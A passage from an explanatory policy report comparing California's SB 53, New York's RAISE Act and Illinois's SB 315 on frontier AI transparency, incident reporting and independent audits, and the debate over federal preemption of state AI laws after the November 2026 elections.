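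By late November 2026, no public case was based on SB 53 itself. After less than a year, that is hard to interpret. It may mean that the large companies complied, since the Act's most visible duties required them to publish documents they were mostly publishing already. It may also mean that the state doesn't know about the breaches. Even after Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation and issued subpoenas, it was complaining that OpenAI would not give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of.

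## Does a law built on common practice keep standards low?

A law that requires only what most companies already do can't require a practice that no company has adopted. Supporters of SB 53 would mostly accept that. Critics are more worried that legislators may treat the problem as solved and other governments may copy the law, leaving a standard that companies wrote for themselves as the highest anyone asks them to meet.

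Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection in its November 2025 paper against using SB 53 as a federal standard. Besides the lack of verification, it found three gaps. SB 53 sets no minimum for a safety framework, so a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. No agency can change which models and incidents the law covers without new legislation. SB 53 also does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale to reduce it, unless the company's own framework promises to.

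No large developer is known to have published a framework as bad as the group's example, and one that did would face many embarrassing questions. But the Act would allow a framework only slightly better than that.

The expert report behind SB 53 warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and said independent verification was necessary to validate companies' claims. Legislators followed the report on transparency but removed the audits from the bill. Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, said it "does a little, not enough".

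### The case for starting low

The usual reply is that a modest law can pass, produces evidence about what companies do, and can be tightened later. SB 1047 would have required much more of companies than SB 53, but Newsom vetoed it.

The critics' own proposal also starts from common practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set standards that could draw on the best practices in companies' voluntary commitments. Unlike SB 53, this would make the best existing practice a minimum for everyone, and an agency could raise that minimum. The group accepts that California can probably update its law when needed, since its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It mainly fears that Congress, which can take years to amend a law, would adopt the same text.

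The claim about evidence is still largely untested, because California has not yet published its first summary of reported incidents. The most important evidence of 2026, about the attack on Hugging Face, became public because the two companies disclosed it. That evidence prompted OpenAI to ask for a stricter Californian law, roughly as supporters expect tightening to happen, but SB 53's reporting duty contributed little to this.

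### Which bills became law

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a model law proposed by Anthropic, with coverage to June 2026. All of them include a written safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

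None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to shut a model down completely. An early version of New York's bill would have forbidden companies to deploy models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that ban. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once it existed as a benchmark, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it.

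Both sides can use this finding. If only modest bills pass, SB 53 was the best available. But if SB 53 weakened the other bills, it may have prevented stronger rules that could have passed elsewhere.

Six bills are also too few to show a general pattern. By July 2026, three had become law, one had been vetoed, and two were still pending. One of the three, the Illinois law, requires independent audits, which goes well beyond what most companies were doing.

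A bill close to common practice can also fail if it has a powerful enough opponent. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, much like SB 53, though it added a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

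### New York weakens its bill

When Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53, it cited New York's RAISE Act as a better model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. This version would have addressed the complaint about missing standards, because a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own framework.

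Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely tracks SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

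This is the best evidence for the lock-in effect, since SB 53 gave Hochul a finished text to align her state's law with. But the bill also faced other pressures. Meta had fought it through industry groups, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of an audit requirement to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In the month Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Without SB 53 as a model, she might have insisted on the original bill or vetoed it.

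The final act still goes somewhat beyond SB 53 by keeping the original bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, making large developers register with the state, and setting higher penalties for repeated violations.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes what may be the most important addition, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could require more detail without another law being passed, which would partly address the complaint that SB 53 can't keep up with the technology. It probably can't restore the ban on risky releases that the legislature removed.

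### Illinois requires audits

Illinois went further. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits. The three laws use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, but they differ in other ways:

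| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
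| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three also shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

From January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

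If a company quietly skips a test it promised in its framework, California might never find out. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the records should notice, and would have to describe the omission in the report if it was material. But if another company promises only to "consider appropriate testing", then considers it and runs no tests, the auditor could find that it had complied.

The NYU Stern Center makes the same criticism of SB 315. The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, and an auditor has little to check when the commitments are vague. SB 315 therefore does a lot to verify compliance but almost nothing to set minimum standards.

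The Illinois law also copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable there either, in which case a 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't help. Pritzker signed the law days before that attack, so legislators couldn't learn from it.

### Who supported the audits?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said it would "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet", according to a copy of WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Three technology trade groups opposed it: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners. Google, xAI and Meta didn't immediately reply to a reporter's request for comment, according to an account reproduced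 by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The trade groups argued, with some reason, that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit. Delaying the requirement until 2028 gives both groups time to learn, and the prospect of guaranteed customers gives them a reason to do so.

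OpenAI supported SB 315, but it was also backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would exempt frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, such as one that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed SB 3444. A company might well prefer an annual audit to the risk of paying for a disaster.

Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators modelled SB 315 on the Californian and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists who wanted a "de facto" national standard. Such lobbying could plausibly keep standards low. Companies that want uniform rules will ask each new state to copy the last one, and each copy makes it harder for the next state to require more.

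But uniformity can also raise standards. A developer that sells one model across the country has to meet the strictest state's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the three laws already amount to a national compliance standard. If so, a single state brought independent audits to nearly every large frontier developer in the country.

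### Certifying models and registering auditors

Two California bills introduced in 2025 also dealt with outside assessment of AI. Under SB 813, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with the state, which would also take complaints about them.

Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to hire an auditor, so neither would have filled the gap in SB 53 by itself. AB 1405 would have helped with the shortage of recognised auditors that the trade groups complained about in Illinois. SB 813 rewarded certification instead of requiring it, so a laggard could have gone without it even if more careful companies sought it. Private certifiers might also have competed for customers by being lenient, unless the state supervised them closely. CSIS reports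 that Virginia and Connecticut have since enacted a similar model, with what they call independent verification organisations.

### Which duties exceed common practice

The annual audit goes further beyond what companies were doing at the end of 2025 than any other duty in the three state laws. The gap may have narrowed by 2028, since six companies accepted an external auditor in the White House accord of September 2026. But a company can leave the accord, and SB 315 also requires companies to publish the auditor's report.

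The 72-hour deadline is a bigger change for Meta than for companies that signed the EU Code, but it is also shorter than the ten days the Code gives those companies to report a death.

Registration also goes beyond common practice, though it only adds paperwork. It could still be useful, because Illinois will publish a list of registered large developers, which should show whether Meta counts as a large developer.

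No state has yet enacted the strongest duty under debate, which is to keep a model off the market if its risks are too high. CSIS cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was good at finding security flaws. Limiting the release was consistent with Anthropic's promises at Seoul, but no authority could have compelled the company to do so, and another company might have released the model more widely.

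### How a minimum can become a maximum

In the United States, Congress can pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a *floor*, which lets states require more, or a *ceiling*, which doesn't.

Suppose Congress adopted SB 53 word for word. California's rules would then apply to the whole country. If the federal law were a floor, Illinois would keep its audits. If it were a ceiling, no state could require more than SB 53 does, and the audits would end. Because large developers already have to follow SB 53, the ceiling would take away more than the federal law added.

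Companies could still do more than the law required, but states could no longer make them. Only Congress or a federal agency with the power to make rules could raise the requirements, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation cares so much about whether a federal law can be updated.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025, would have blocked state rules while setting almost no federal ones. Later proposals included more federal requirements. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers similar to those in state laws and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology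 companies would use such a preemption provision to get state laws struck down in court.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If such a law took effect in early 2027 and applied to SB 315, it would block the Illinois audits for their first two years.

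In July the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It proposed audits as well as transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so its ceiling would have been higher than SB 53's requirements. But it would also have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of all three state laws.

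### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan announced that her bill would become a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

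If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required reports within 15 days on a long list of incidents, while a state required them within 72 hours on a short list. Each would be stricter in one respect. A court could compare the laws duty by duty or as a whole, and the two methods might lead to different answers.

The industry argues that a floor could leave companies with much the same patchwork as before. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in the debate that preemption was not an end in itself and that what mattered was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)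 notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of three similar laws for a handful of very large developers.

Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Such a law would be harder to pass, but it would give states less reason to go further, which would make the dispute over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling less important.

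National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* calls preemption by Congress "far less likely" since the elections. But Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds needed in both houses to override a veto. Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance for light-touch regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. The president would presumably want a ceiling in exchange for signing any new duties, and most Democrats would resist one. The most likely result for now is no federal law, which would leave the state laws in place.

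The administration can still pressure the states without Congress. It keeps the December 2025 executive order and the Justice Department task force that the order created to challenge state AI laws, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Butler argues that neither the president nor an agency can displace state law in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

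He may be right, but a state can back down before a court decides. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its own AI law, which dealt with different risks, while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Butler's group said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.
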